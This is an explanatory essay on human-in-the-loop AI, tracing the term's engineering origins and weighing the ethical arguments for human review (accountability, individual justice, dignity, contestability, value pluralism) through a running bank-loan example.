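# Human-in-the-loop AI: what it means, why it is asked for, and whether it makes AI decisions more ethical

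## What it means to have a human in the loop

Human-in-the-loop AI gives people a deliberate part in how an AI system learns or reaches decisions. In the strict sense, the human in the loop is someone whose input the system needs before a decision can take effect. Lawmakers, engineers and ethicists often propose it as a remedy for automated decisions that are unfair or that nobody is accountable for. But the phrase covers several designs, which give the person very different amounts of power.

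A woman asks her bank for a loan of €10,000. A scoring model uses her income, debts and payment history to estimate how likely she is to default, and recommends refusal. What happens next depends on how the bank has set up the process.

The bank may require a clerk to approve every decision. The recommendation appears on the clerk's screen, and the bank sends no letter until the clerk confirms or changes the recommendation. This clerk is a human in the loop. A reviewer is a person who checks, approves or changes a system's output in this way, and an override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the recommendation.

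The bank may instead let the system send its refusals automatically after an hour, during which the clerk can stop them. The clerk is then a human on the loop, someone who watches a system that runs by default and who can halt it or change what it does.

In the design with the least human involvement, no clerk sees the application. A manager has already set the minimum score, the data the model may use, and the largest sum it may grant. Humans are out of the loop for this applicant because nobody acts on her case between her application and the bank's letter. If the manager also decides whether, when, and for what the bank uses the model, she is the human in command.

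To see how much these positions differ, suppose everyone at the bank is ill one morning. If a clerk must approve the decision, the application waits in a queue. If a clerk may veto it, the refusal goes out an hour later. Under the manager's rules, the decision goes out as usual.

### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "human in the loop" is much older than the ethical hopes that people now attach to it. For *Human Where?*, Anderson and Fort (2022) searched old technical documents by hand and found the earliest printed use in a 1958 report of the US Naval Research Laboratory, though engineers probably said it aloud well before that. The loop was a control loop, the circuit through which a machine measures its own error and corrects it. These machines aimed missiles. Birmingham and Taylor, who worked on such systems in the early 1950s, treated the operator as one more component. They valued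 the operator's adaptability, since a person will make the best of a badly designed system, but it also meant that a formula for human behaviour in one loop failed in the next. So they wanted the operator's task to be "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier".

Flight and navigation raised the same problems, and engineers in those fields added the role of monitoring an automatic system for safety, which Birmingham and Taylor had kept separate. Specialists call this supervisory control. In 1963 Joseph Shea, who managed the Apollo programme, listed "man out of the loop" among current catchphrases. The pilot who flies some stretches by hand and leaves others to the autopilot is still a standard example. *Humans in the Loop*, by the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), uses it too.

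The debate on autonomous weapons turned the catchphrases into a classification. The earliest use of "on the loop" that Anderson and Fort found, from 2000, concerns touch devices for exploring virtual museum objects and is unrelated to supervision. By 2011 the phrase described people who monitor the mission planning of military drones. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, sorted robotic weapons by the role humans play in them. An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input at all. A US Defense Department directive from the same year used different terms. As Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out, the directive calls an on-the-loop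 weapon a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" and counts it as a type of autonomous weapon.

Anderson and Fort date a third meaning of "human in the loop" to 1993, when machine learning began to use it for a person who trains an algorithm. In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI applied the whole vocabulary to ethics and added "human in command", meaning the ability to oversee a system's overall activity, including its social and legal effects, and to decide when and how to use it.

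Anderson and Fort argue from this history that the vocabulary rests on two conflicting ideas of the human, as a component that engineers should remove when they can and as an overseer who ought to stay. They would replace it with a scale that rates how far people take part in making a technology. The history supports their criticism better than their proposed replacement. An engineering term can be useful in ethics whatever its origin, as long as its users say which position they mean.

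*What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, a glossary entry from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), gives a single definition that covers people who give guidance, people who correct errors and people who make final decisions. In 2022, the same institute held a conference whose slogan reversed the phrase, putting AI in the loop and humans in charge.

### Levels of automation

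Engineers had long seen that "in" and "out" were too crude, so they used a scale instead. The best-known version, from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), has ten levels, ranging from a computer that offers no help to one that acts on its own and ignores the person. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, while at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before going ahead. The model applies the levels separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The bank might fully automate the gathering of payment records but hardly automate the choice at all. The paper also warns that automation changes people's work rather than just reducing it. The clerk who used to assess applicants now checks the computer's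 assessments, which is a different and possibly harder job.

### The gate and the switch

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) argues that the move from level 5 to level 6 on the ten-level scale is a change in kind, though it looks like any other step. At level 5 the system acts only if a human approves, while at level 6 it acts unless a human vetoes the action within a limited time. The paper bases its definitions on this difference in the human's causal role.

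On one account, a person is in the loop of a decision process if and only if no causal chain in that process can effectively produce a decision without the person's contribution. The system pauses until the person acts. This role is called constitutive because the person's act is part of what makes the decision.

For a person to be on the loop, every default chain, the course events take when nobody outside the process intervenes, must produce a decision. There must also be a possible chain in which the person intervenes and so prevents, modifies or overrides the decision or the process itself. Baum and Laux call this role corrective.

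The word "effectively" in the first definition settles whether a clerk who signs every refusal without reading it is still in the loop. Baum and Laux say the clerk is, provided that the signature is mandatory, because then no refusal takes effect without it. A clerk who has only a veto is on the loop. If this clerk reads a file carefully and lets the refusal go out, the clerk has made no causal difference to that letter. Baum and Laux do not think the attention was wasted, since the clerk would have caught a defective letter, and such watchfulness is much of good oversight. If the clerk does use the veto, the clerk becomes necessary for that one outcome, though still not for the process.

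Whether a human is in the loop depends largely on what counts as "the process". Baum and Laux describe a car that changes lanes only when the driver confirms, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The same driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. The bank could similarly require a human signature on every loan it grants but send refusals automatically. It could then truthfully say that a human approves its loans, even though no human reviewed the woman's application before she was refused.

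Corrective involvement also varies with its timing:

- *Synchronous* intervention comes before the individual decision takes effect. The clerk with an hour to veto is an example.
- *Asynchronous* intervention comes afterwards and changes later decisions. An auditor who reads last week's refusals and orders the bank to retrain the model may help next month's applicants, but not this one. If the bank held all its letters until the weekly review, the auditor's role would be synchronous after all, only slow.
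- *Anticipatory* intervention sets the limits before the system runs. The manager's rules are of this kind, but only if she can inspect the results and revise the rules. A choice that nobody can revisit is, for Baum and Laux, just design.

So the manager is on the loop, even though the applicant saw no sign of a human. Baum and Laux expect anticipatory control to matter most for AI agents, because these may work too fast, too opaquely and on too large a scale for anyone to correct each action. AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and act on their own between human inputs. The expectation is plausible, but anticipatory control changes what the person judges. The manager can judge only whether the range of possible refusals is acceptable, whereas the clerk judges a particular refusal.

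Other writers divide the categories differently, and work in computability theory sorts designs by how a machine may consult a person. The 2019 expert group defined "in the loop" as the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle, and added that this is often neither possible nor desirable, according to a summary by the law firm Kramer Levin, *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. In Baum and Laux's terms, a capability to intervene is a switch. Crootof and colleagues define the human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular decision made together with an algorithm, and they acknowledge that this includes people whom others would place on the loop. The table applies each definition to the bank. Human Rights Watch wrote its definition for weapons, so that row is an analogy.

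| Whose definition | Clerk must approve | Clerk has an hour to veto | Manager sets the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
| EU expert group, as quoted by Kramer Levin | In the loop | In the loop | On the loop, or in command |
| Crootof and colleagues | In the loop | In the loop | Off the loop |
| Baum and Laux | In the loop | On the loop | On the loop, if she can revise the rules |

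The approving clerk is the only case that everyone labels the same way. A bank that promises "a human in the loop" but offers a one-hour veto may or may not be telling the truth, depending on which definition its customers have in mind. The advantage of Baum and Laux's definition is that anyone can check whether a system meets it by asking what would happen if the person did nothing.

### Holding the position and being able to use it

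Having a human in the loop does not guarantee that the person's review is effective. If a clerk has to confirm four hundred refusals in a morning, every refusal still needs human approval, but the clerk checks almost nothing.

Writers disagree on whether such a clerk should count as a human in the loop. Human Rights Watch classes a weapon as fully autonomous if the operator's oversight is too limited to matter. Crootof and colleagues deliberately include people who merely rubber-stamp decisions, although some of their own earlier writings demanded "meaningful" involvement. They want to study what the law actually does, and the law often puts people in the loop without making sure that they can do the job. Baum and Laux's two definitions specify only where a person stands, and their further definition, of a human overseer, adds what the person must be capable of. An overseer is systematically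 prepared for the role and is in a position to monitor operations consciously and intervene when necessary to reduce the risks from the AI substantially.

This third definition matters because the EU's AI Act uses the term "human oversight" for the duty it places on high-risk systems. According to Baum and Laux, oversight is always a form of being on the loop. An overseer stands outside the process and can correct it, whereas a clerk who must click "approve" is part of it. A well-prepared person with a veto may therefore protect applicants better than an unprepared person whose signature is required, even though the signature looks like the stronger safeguard. One employee can hold both roles, but Baum and Laux see a conflict of interest in this and suggest that a second, independent person review the overall pattern of decisions.

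How the person arrives at a judgement also matters. Baum and Laux distinguish people who think alongside a system, which they call complementary intelligence, from people who think through it, which they call hybrid intelligence. A judge who weighs a risk score against her own reading of the case is an example of the first, because she could have reached her view without the score. A surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only because software draws them into his field of view is an example of the second. Their most troubling case is an intensive care clinician who supervises an automatic warning system. Over the years, his sense of which patients are in danger has come to follow the system's predictions, so he can override it, but his opinion is no longer fully independent. A loan clerk who learned the trade from a model's scores would have the same problem.

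Two biases can distort a reviewer's judgement even when the design is sound. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. It is therefore hard to tell from a low override rate alone whether the model is good or the reviewer has stopped checking its output.

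The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data, examined this problem in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). A digest by the law firm Fox Rothschild, *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems per the EDPS* (2025), includes among the myths the beliefs that automation leaves human judgement untouched and that systems reliably hand over control in unusual situations. The second belief concerns deferral, a design in which the system decides the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to a person. Deferral works only if the system can tell which cases are doubtful, and the digest warns that most systems judge their own limits badly. If a system wrongly refused a case with high confidence, that person would never see it. In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) asks for more formal and robust oversight where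 a decision puts people's rights at high risk, and accepts lighter arrangements elsewhere. A contributor to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2025) questions whether a person's mere presence brings accountability or is largely symbolic.

### Training the system and deciding the case

People also shape a system before it is in use, by choosing its data and labeling the examples it learns from. In active learning, for instance, the system repeatedly selects the examples it is least certain about, and a person labels them. Machine-learning researchers call this person a human in the loop, a term a lawyer might also use for the clerk.

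Labelling training data and reviewing individual decisions have little in common. Someone who marked thousands of old loan files as "good" or "bad" has influenced every decision the model will ever recommend, including the one about our applicant, whom they have never heard of. The clerk can change her outcome, but doing so doesn't change the model. If the labels led the model to undervalue part-time work, the clerk would have to catch that mistake in each application it affected. Good labels, in turn, wouldn't help an applicant whose payslip was scanned upside down. Readers therefore learn very little from a claim that a system has "human involvement" unless they know which kind.

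Crootof and colleagues call their own focus on the individual decision misleading, because people are involved throughout automated systems, choosing the question, selecting the data, carrying out the result and evaluating it later. Whether any of them is "in the loop" depends on where one draws the loop. Their example is the lift. If its task is to move up and down on request, no human is in the loop, since the lift operators have gone. If the task includes deciding which floor to go to, the passenger is in the loop and does most of the thinking. A bank can likewise, deliberately or not, describe its lending process in a way that puts a human in the loop or leaves one out.

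### Accurate but unacceptable

One reason to want a person in the loop is that a model can make a kind of error that no accuracy test will show. Suppose a bank's model lowers a loan applicant's score because her account shows a payment to an undertaker, and the model has learned, correctly, that people default more often in the year after a death in the family. The prediction is statistically accurate, in that among many such applicants, about as many default as the model forecasts. Many people would still find it indecent for a bank to turn down a widow because she had just buried her husband. The output is factually sound but fails on social correctness, which is whether it is acceptable by the norms and values of the people it affects.

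"Social correctness" has no settled technical meaning, but researchers have studied similar ideas, mostly for language models. Vijjini, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *SocialGaze*, had models judge whether an action was socially acceptable, such as asking neighbours to keep their pets indoors at night, and found that the models' verdicts often differed from the human consensus. When they prompted GPT-3.5, now a very old model, to describe the situation from several people's viewpoints before judging, its agreement with human judgements rose by up to 11 points on F1, a standard accuracy measure that runs to 100. *Cultural Compass* (2026) separates norms about what a user may do on a chatbot's advice from norms about how the chatbot should address the user. The bank's letter could break both kinds of norm, by refusing the widow on such a ground and by telling her so in a cheerful tone.

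Researchers can use a consensus as a standard to measure against, but there may not be one. Other borrowers, who pay for defaults through their interest rates, might defend the decision to refuse the widow. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) treats such disagreement as normal. On its account, a society holds together less through deep shared values than through shared ways of settling conflicts, including a sense of what is appropriate. If that is right, a clerk cannot simply look up the community's norm and must rely on a personal sense of decency, formed in one place and one line of work. Whether it matches that of the people who receive the letters depends a good deal on whom the bank has hired.

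## The ethical arguments for involving a human

Philosophers and lawyers have offered reasons for keeping a human in the loop besides catching mistakes, and some of these would hold even if the human never improved a decision. Suppose the bank's clerks refuse as many people who would have repaid as the scoring model does, and are just as hard on widows. The bank could let them go if catching mistakes were the only reason to keep them.

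### Someone to answer for the harm

Moral responsibility normally requires control. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that we may hold a person responsible for an act only if she knew the facts surrounding it, could freely decide what to do, and had alternatives to choose from. People who use ordinary machines usually meet these conditions. A man who burns down his house with a candle is to blame because everybody knows what a candle can do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame because candles don't explode in normal use. In effect, the maker passes control to the user through the operating manual, even if that manual is unwritten.

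Machines that keep learning after delivery upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a good deal of money is lost. The building's operators did nothing wrong. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory, and that learning by trial and error involves some errors. Nobody had enough control to deserve the blame, and Matthias calls this a responsibility gap.

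A gap alone is no reason to hire a reviewer. When a remotely steered vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm on Mars, as Matthias points out, society blames nobody and spreads the cost. To get from the gap to a human in the loop, one needs a further premise, that for some harms this won't do. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, defends such a premise for killing in war. He imagines an autonomous weapon that bombs a column of soldiers who have already laid down their arms, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument runs as follows:

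1. A war can be just only if someone can justly answer for the deaths in it.
2. When an autonomous weapon kills on its own decision, neither its designers, nor the commanding officer, nor the machine can justly answer for the death.
3. So it is wrong to send such weapons to war.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect. He argues that an army that kills people without anyone being answerable treats them like "vermin", and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and what the reasons were. He accepts that war brings accidents in which nobody is at fault, but he rejects a weapon that typically produces such cases.

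If a human has to approve each strike, the second premise seems to fail, because that person can answer for the strike. The same reasoning supports involving the clerk at the bank, since the applicant may also want to know who refused her and why. But a loan matters much less than a life, so Sparrow's premise may not apply to it.

Neither philosopher expected this remedy to last. Sparrow grants that human approval avoids the problem in the short to medium term, but he expects armies to drop it because battles keep getting faster and a human who must approve every shot becomes a handicap. Matthias discusses human checking in a footnote, using the example of a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. He observes that if a hospital could put an expert beside every such machine, it wouldn't need the machine.

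Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, gives a more practical version of the argument. A person who will bear the consequences of a mistake has an incentive to prevent it, and Rahwan can think of no substitute for this until someone finds a way to punish algorithms. This person could be a drone operator at the controls or a programmer who spends years developing a self-driving car. The programmer is at most on the loop, so accountability doesn't necessarily require a human reviewer.

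Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman replies to Sparrow that our existing moral understanding of war is enough to settle who is to blame for any wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* also rejects Sparrow's argument and holds that such weapons are not wrong in principle. If these critics are right, the bank or the army is answerable even without a human in the loop.

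Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, has the opposite worry, that a human in the loop fills the gap too easily. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator nearest to the accident takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed, bought and deployed it. *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, a talk abstract from the University of Miami School of Law, connects the problem with the phrase "human in the loop", which implies that human judgement can always override automation, while in practice several parties share control. According to Crootof and colleagues, US judges regularly hold such operators liable for accidents involving robots. Crootof and colleagues also distinguish the crumple zone from the "liability sponge",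 a person who absorbs blame without necessarily shielding anyone else.

There is a decent reply to Elish, but it covers only some reviewers. Crootof and colleagues think it can be legitimate to hold the person in the loop responsible if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. A physician who treats a program's advice as one consideration among several may meet that standard, but a clerk who has to confirm four hundred refusals in a morning does not. The standard is Matthias's control condition applied to the reviewer, so anyone who uses that condition to show that there is a responsibility gap must also apply it to the person meant to fill the gap.

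Li (2026) argues in *Metis AI* that some tasks require a named person to bear responsibility even when a computer could do them easily, and that a diagnosis signed by a physician is a different social act from the same diagnosis produced by an algorithm. This comes close to saying that a signature matters even when the signer has no control over the decision. Li seems right about what a signature does, but that doesn't make it fair to require one from a physician who had no chance to review the diagnosis.

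### The case on its own merits

Suppose the woman who wants €10,000 has one default on her record, from the month her employer went bankrupt and stopped paying wages. The model's data includes past defaults but not the reasons for them, so the model gives her the same score as other people with one default.

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, examines the ideal of individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. Statistical models only compare and generalise, and Binns concludes that only human judgement can serve this kind of justice in a meaningful way. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, sees the same conflict in court. Predictive algorithms take their authority from patterns in whole populations, while the law has traditionally gained its credibility from careful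 attention to the individual.

The demand for individual justice differs from a complaint about missing data. Crootof and colleagues describe a system that estimates the risk of a medical treatment and assumes that the patient can have a blood transfusion if necessary. The estimate is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a physician who knows the patient will adjust it. They call this situational correction. An engineer could also fix the problem by adding a field for patients who refuse blood. Adding fields would not satisfy the demand for individual justice, because even with ten thousand columns, including one for bankrupt employers, the model would still give the applicant the score of people like her.

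The discretion that lets a clerk consider unpaid wages also lets the clerk consider an applicant's accent. Two applicants with identical files may get different answers from different clerks, or from the same clerk at different times. Some designers built automated systems specifically to avoid prejudiced human decisions. Crootof and colleagues warn that if tailoring decisions to individual cases becomes the default, a system stops treating similar cases alike and loses its efficiency, as well as its accuracy wherever the human introduces errors.

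One may also doubt whether the clerk meets Binns's ideal. The clerk presumably accepts unpaid wages as an excuse for the default because people who miss a payment for that reason usually pay again once they have work. That is still a generalisation from earlier cases, though one more favourable to the applicant, and without any such generalisation it is hard to see what the "merits" of a loan application would be. The ideal is easier to defend in a criminal court, where the decision depends partly on what the person did and deserves, than in a bank, where it depends almost entirely on what the applicant will do next.

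Defenders of discretion can answer the worry about prejudice by confining discretion to exceptions. The rule, or the model, governs ordinary cases, and a person may depart from it in unusual ones. US sentencing guidelines have worked roughly this way since the Supreme Court made them advisory. The guidelines cannot list every mitigating circumstance, so judges adjust the result. But a legal scholar quoted by Crootof and colleagues reports that judges feel freer every year to ignore the guidelines, and that when they do, they almost always give a lower sentence. The guidelines may be too harsh, but exceptions that nearly always go the same way have started to become a new, unwritten rule.

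### A decision from someone who can understand it

A person can receive a correct decision and still feel treated as an object. According to the argument from dignity, institutions should treat people as persons with a point of view of their own, and a system that settles an important matter from stored data treats them as objects. A human should therefore make the decisions that matter. To explain how such a system objectifies people, Crootof and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lee Bygrave, who feared that a person's "data shadow" would come to count for more than the person. They also cite the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who distinguished seven ways of treating somebody as an object. At least two of these fit a bank's loan model. It treats applicants as interchangeable, since anyone with the same entries would get the same score, and it takes no account of what a refusal will be like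 for them.

On one view, the human contributes the capacity to understand. A contributor to Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars review one another's work, writes that courts and other bureaucracies owe people a hearing before someone who can feel what is at stake, such as the boredom and violence of prison or the need that follows when benefits stop. The contributor cites *Morgan v. United States*, a classic case in administrative law, for the rule that whoever hears a case must also decide it. An official who only gathers information for a machine would break that rule. Following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, Li holds that real mutual understanding requires sincerity, which an AI system can simulate but cannot have. Li treats this limit as permanent, though that conclusion depends on a disputed view of machine minds.

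The first objection comes from Tal Zarsky, a law professor who formulated the dignity argument himself and then called it "neo-Luddite" and "anachronistic", as Crootof and colleagues report. In his view, assurances that the process is precise, effective and free of discrimination would also help to protect a person's dignity. For example, an applicant whose case is decided by a clerk who never looks up from the screen would probably have preferred an automated system that sent a polite letter and wrongly refused fewer people.

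Another law professor, Aziz Huq, discusses the issue as "a right to a human decision", focusing on government uses of machine learning. In a passage that Crootof and colleagues quote, he notes that training data are generally the product of human action and can therefore reproduce the blind spots of the people who made them. This weakens the contrast between human and machine decisions on which such a right depends. The loan model was trained on thousands of old human decisions, some of them careless or spiteful, so the applicant is choosing between the judgement of one clerk today and the averaged judgement of many past clerks.

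Crootof and colleagues separate two versions of the dignity argument. On the strong version, the mere presence of a human makes a decision more humane. The clerk who never looks up is a counterexample, or at least a serious problem for it. On the weak version, a human protects dignity by doing something useful for the person concerned, such as taking account of her circumstances or letting her dispute the result. Crootof and colleagues find the weak version perhaps more palatable, and it is easier to apply because one can check whether the clerk did any of these things. But if something else could do them equally well, dignity on this version gives no separate reason to involve a human.

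Dignity is not at stake when an automatic defence system shoots down an incoming missile or an algorithm predicts which sewers need repair. It matters most in decisions such as prison sentences. Crootof and colleagues think it might justify keeping a judge even if an algorithm predicted reoffending more accurately, which they consider "an immense if".

### A way to answer back

Suppose the applicant does get to see a clerk. She explains the bankruptcy and the missing wages, and the clerk agrees that the refusal is unfair but says the computer won't allow anything else. Crootof and colleagues take a similar example from *Strange Loops*, an article by Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, in which the clerk works at an American motor vehicle office. Such a clerk can listen and take the blame but cannot change the decision.

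The argument from contestability is that people are entitled to dispute decisions that seriously affect them. To do so, they must know the grounds for the decision, and someone must be able to hear a reason nobody anticipated and change the outcome because of it. An automated system can respond only to the reasons its designers provided for, so a person with authority over the result has to be available. Crootof and colleagues connect this with the legitimacy of law, which depends partly on people being able to tell their own story. They can do so properly only if they know the other side's story. For example, someone who learns why she lost her job can decide whether to accept the decision or how to fight it.

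Automation can also make people less inclined to object. Queen's University's *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Technical Detail. It's an Ethical Position* argues that we can ask a biased person to explain herself, but the same outcome from a system looks like the result of following the rules.

The premise that only a human can take in an unanticipated reason has weakened more than the argument's other premises. It was plainly true when the alternative was a scoring model with fixed columns. But a language model can read a letter about a bankrupt employer and pick out the relevant point, and a bank could connect such a model to its lending system. The model might not give the point its proper weight, but the premise can no longer be assumed. The need for authority remains, because somebody must be entitled to reverse the bank's decision and be prepared to explain it to the applicant.

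The clerk may also not know why the model gave the score it did. Some models are so complex that even their designers can't say how they reach a result. An explanation from the clerk would then be, as Crootof and colleagues put it, "little more than a post hoc rationalization". They point to French administrative law, which requires a human who can explain the algorithm's reasons. The bank could instead let the clerk set the score aside and decide the application afresh, so that the clerk can honestly give their own reasons.

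Contestability doesn't require anyone to approve every decision beforehand. The bank could send its refusals automatically and offer a proper appeal to anyone who wants one. The appeal clerk would be on the loop, able to correct a decision after it is made. This costs the bank much less than having someone check every file, but it moves part of the work to the applicants, who have to notice a mistake and find the time and confidence to complain. The woman with the unpaid wages might do that, but others with an equally good case won't.

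### When people disagree about what is right

The arguments above depend on a careful person recognising the right decision, but people often disagree about what it is. Some philosophers regard this disagreement as a reason to keep a human in the loop. *Constructing Ethical AI Based on the "Human-in-the-Loop" System* (2023), from the philosophy department of Xi'an Jiaotong University, argues that Bentham's utilitarianism, Rawls's theory of distributive justice, virtue ethics and communitarianism all give guidance too unclear to turn into an algorithm for sharing out resources. Philosophers haven't resolved the conflicts between these theories, and a programmer who picks one only hides the disagreement. On this view, people must therefore keep making ethical judgements themselves.

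A program could also learn moral judgements from examples, without a moral theory. The same article describes tests of one such system, Ask Delphi, from the Allen Institute for AI. In September 2023, Delphi labelled killing one person to save 100,000 as wrong, but labelled it reasonable when the number was written as "a hundred thousand". A current model would be unlikely to make that mistake, so it is weak evidence about today's systems. Delphi also labelled it wrong to give a job to a relative instead of an equally qualified stranger. The philosopher Colin Allen, who tested it in 2021, objected that this went against a Western consensus that people have obligations to their families. Many Western employers would agree with Delphi and call hiring the relative nepotism. Even a perfectly consistent system would have to favour one of these views.

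Li uses a distinction from the organisational theorist Karl Weick to explain why more data won't help with such cases. Weick distinguishes uncertainty, where people lack information, from equivocality, where they have the information but interpret it differently. The bank's staff already know that bereaved customers default more often, but they disagree about whether it is fair to use that fact. Li argues that concepts such as fairness are permanently open to dispute, so a rule containing them can't determine how it should be applied to a new case.

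But it doesn't necessarily follow that a person should decide, because the clerk hasn't settled the conflict between Bentham and Rawls either. If the theories disagree and no method can rank them, giving the decision to one human replaces the programmer's hidden choice with the clerk's. *Constructing Ethical AI* acknowledges the same problem with the people who label training data, whose conflicts pass into the model. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* also disputes the underlying idea, defended by Purves, Jenkins and Strawser in the debate on weapons, that nobody can put moral reasoning into code.

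Rahwan starts from this weakness. He thinks a human in the loop works well when everyone shares the goal. All the passengers want the plane to land safely, so a pilot who supervises the autopilot can act for every one of them. He also gives the example of a lending system that wrongly treats an adult as too young for credit because somebody mistyped her age. A clerk who sees her photograph may notice the mistake. Nobody wants that error, so the clerk doesn't need a political mandate to correct it.

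Rahwan proposes "society in the loop" for systems that affect many people whose interests conflict, such as an algorithm that controls millions of self-driving cars or one that selects the news for millions of citizens. He sums it up as a human in the loop plus a social contract. A social contract, in the tradition that goes back to Thomas Hobbes, is an agreement by which people accept a common authority because they all benefit from the cooperation it makes possible. Rahwan wants a similar agreement about algorithms, in which he says society would have to settle how to trade off values, such as security against privacy or one definition of fairness against another, and who benefits and who loses. For example, it would have to decide whether a safer self-driving car should mainly protect its passengers, who bought it, or the pedestrians around it.

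Governments already make such choices. Rahwan notes that they could eliminate road accidents by setting the speed limit to zero, but that would also eliminate driving. So they set a higher limit, and citizens who dislike it can vote, campaign and eventually replace the people responsible. Citizens have no comparable way to influence the trade-offs inside an algorithm. Ethicists and lawyers can't always state what they want in a form engineers can implement, and engineers can't always describe what their systems do in a form ethicists can judge. Values also change during this work, as when smartphones changed what people regard as private.

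To find out what people expect, Rahwan and his colleagues built a public website that asks visitors to resolve dilemmas for driverless cars, and by 2017 it had collected more than 30 million decisions. These decisions are a valuable record of opinion, but they fall well short of a contract, because the visitors did not negotiate with anyone or agree to be bound by the result, and pedestrians without internet access were not consulted. They also leave open two old problems in social contract theory, namely who should count as "society" and what happens to a minority that keeps losing.

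Still, Rahwan has identified something the other arguments miss. A kind clerk can approve the widow's loan despite the payment to the undertaker, but has no standing to decide how much extra interest all the other customers should pay to fund such kindness. That decision belongs to whoever sets the bank's policy or, if most banks use similar models, to the legislature.

### If the clerk makes nothing better

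The clerks in the earlier example were no better than the model, but clerks could also make its decisions worse. Suppose a careful comparison shows that the model alone wrongly refuses 50 out of every 1,000 applicants, and that the model with a clerk wrongly refuses 70.

If there are more mistakes after the clerk gets involved, the argument about catching errors fails. So does Rahwan's point about incentives, because motivating the clerk to prevent mistakes is then no use. The weak version of the dignity argument loses force to the extent that it relies on the clerk to adjust the decision to the person.

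Sparrow's argument from respect does not depend on human involvement improving results, since he wants someone to answer for deaths even if the number of deaths stayed the same. His second argument does depend on results, because it claims that armies would behave much worse if nobody could prosecute war crimes. The demand for individual justice and the strong version of the dignity argument do not, because they concern how the bank should treat an applicant. The case for contestability depends partly on results, since being heard may be worth something in itself, but an appeals process that never corrected a mistake would be a sham.

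Under value pluralism, the comparison itself is suspect because it counts a refusal as wrong when the applicant would have repaid. Someone who thinks the bank should sometimes lend to people who may well default would count errors differently, and might find that the clerks had done better.

An accuracy test therefore cannot refute the arguments from respect, individual justice and dignity, but acting on them leaves some people worse off. In the example, 20 more people in every 1,000 lose a loan so that all 1,000 can have a human decision, and it is not at all clear that those 20 would agree to this. The arguments also depend on what clerks actually do. A clerk who signs files without reading them shows no respect and does no individual justice. Researchers can find out whether clerks have the time and authority to do better.

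### Nine jobs for one person

Lawmakers who require a human rarely say which of these purposes they have in mind. Crootof and colleagues sort the purposes into nine roles, some more respectable than others, and note that one person often fills several at once. The table applies these roles to the bank, and its last column shows whether each role makes sense only if the person improves what the system does.

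| Role | What the clerk does at the bank | Must the clerk improve results? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixes errors, adjusts for circumstances, counters bias | Yes |
| Resilience | Takes over or stops the system when it breaks down | Yes, in an emergency |
| Justificatory | Gives the applicant reasons | No |
| Dignitary | Treats the applicant as a person | Not on the strong version |
| Accountability | Bears moral or legal responsibility | No |
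| Stand-in | Shows that the bank has done something about automation | No |
| Friction | Slows the process down | No, the delay is the purpose |
| Warm body | Keeps a job | No |
| Interface | Enters data and passes on the result | No |

Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are mainly stand-ins. Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy whom they cite, thinks this does harm, because the human's presence makes a faulty government algorithm look legitimate while nobody repairs it. The warm body role, which is to protect jobs, is also often presented as error correction. Professionals who want to keep their jobs can easily argue that they are needed to catch mistakes, and lawmakers who accept the argument may never consider requiring a better algorithm instead. There are honest reasons to protect jobs, but the protection benefits the professionals in the loop,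 and it harms patients if a doctor who keeps her job injures more of them than the algorithm would.

The roles also require different powers. A clerk who corrects errors must be able to change the result. A clerk who justifies decisions must understand how the system reached them but does not need the power to change them. A clerk who absorbs liability may only need to be present.

For this reason, a bank's safeguard can serve one purpose well and defeat another. Suppose that, after complaints that nobody is accountable, the bank makes its clerks personally answerable for bad loans. If a clerk overrides a refusal and the customer defaults, the loss goes on the clerk's record. If the clerk lets the refusal stand, nothing goes on the record, because a customer who never got the loan can't show that she would have repaid it. Now suppose the woman with the unpaid wages applies, and the clerk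 reads her file, believes her, and is nine-tenths sure that she will repay. Approving the loan still carries a one-in-ten chance of a loss on the clerk's record, while refusing it carries none, so the clerk refuses. Accountability has improved, because every approved loan now has a name attached to it, but the clerks no longer correct wrongful refusals, which the bank may also have wanted them to do.

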